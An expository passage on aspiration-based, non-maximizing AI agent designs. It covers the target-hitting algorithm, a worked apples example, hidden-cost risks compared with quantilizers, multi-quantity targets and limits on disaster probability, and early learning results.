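Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design agents that try to bring some quantity to a target level, called an aspiration, instead of getting the highest score. More of the quantity need not be better. It could be the number of apples in a kitchen or the temperature of a room. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, an overview of the project, describes the approach as largely complementary to quantilizing.

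Hitting a target on average is easy if the method doesn't matter. An agent could randomize between making the quantity as high as possible and as low as possible, with the odds set to give the right average. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) shows how bad this could be: an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The post's own algorithm uses less extreme actions where it can. The agent first calculates the highest and lowest average totals it could reach from each state and after each action. It then repeats these steps:

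1. Give each action its own target, which is the current target or, if that is out of reach after the action, the nearest total within reach.
2. Choose one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Pick between the two at random, with odds that make their targets average to the current one.
4. Take the action and see what happens. Set the new target at the same relative position in the new state's range as the action's target had in the action's range.

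In the post's example, an agent wants an average of 2.5 apples. It can walk to a market, take public transport that has a two-thirds chance of getting there in time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy 3 apples or 6. Walking yields an average of 3 to 6 apples, public transport yields 2 to 4, and staying at home yields none.

If the agent compares walking with staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it considers transport, it can use that option every time, because 2.5 lies within the option's range of 2 to 4. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way through that range, the agent's new target on arrival is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It therefore buys six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise. Two-thirds of 3.75 is 2.5, so the overall average is the same as before.

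The post proves that the agent always meets a reachable target on average if its model of the world is correct. The proof needs no base distribution and holds however the agent chooses its two actions. But it covers only the quantity the agent targets and puts no limit on hidden costs. Suppose an agent facing the hundred plans targets a score of 95.5, the 0.1-quantilizer's average. It could choose plans 91 and 100 with equal odds. If plan 100 has a hidden cost of 1,000, the agent's expected cost is 500, compared with 100 for the quantilizer. If the agent instead drew its two plans at random, one from those above the target and one from those below, it would still take plan 100 about 17 per cent of the time.

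The safety of these agents therefore depends on how they choose among the actions that meet the target. Dima, Fischer and colleagues discuss several criteria in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). An agent could avoid states from which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. It could stay close in KL divergence to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, which brings back something like γ as an option. Or it could choose at random, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. The same argument supports quantilizing with a uniform base distribution. It depends on most of the available actions being harmless, which is true of edits to a text file but may not be true of settings for a power station's controls.

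Dima and colleagues also extend the method to several quantities at once, such as the number of apples, the number of oranges and the total price. The target becomes a region, for instance ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent uses one more reference policy than there are quantities. With two quantities, the average results of the three policies form a triangle, and the agent can reach any target inside it. With one quantity, the two reference policies are normally the ones that push it as high and as low as possible, though more moderate ones could replace them, according to the 2024 post. If the agent chooses an action whose range doesn't include its target, it follows one of the reference policies from then on. Moderate policies make such an agent less extreme, but designers then have to find policies they trust, much as they would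 have to find a γ they trust.

Designers can use several quantities to limit the chance of particular disasters. Each quantity can be 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, so the designers of a grid controller could require at least a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand and at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a blackout. This requires no γ, and the limit on blackouts doesn't loosen as the agent gets better at its task. But the designers have to name each event in advance and trust the agent's model to predict it, while the k/q bound also covers disasters that nobody has named.

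These guarantees apply to planning with a known model that has finitely many states and never revisits a state. Larger tasks would require learning. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on a two-month internship that Heitzig supervised, adapts two standard learning algorithms to aim for a target. The results were promising when the agent only had to choose repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs, but fell short in more complex settings. Dima and colleagues mention encouraging early experiments with a single quantity, but in the corrected version of their paper, from February 2025, they still leave learning with several quantities to future work.
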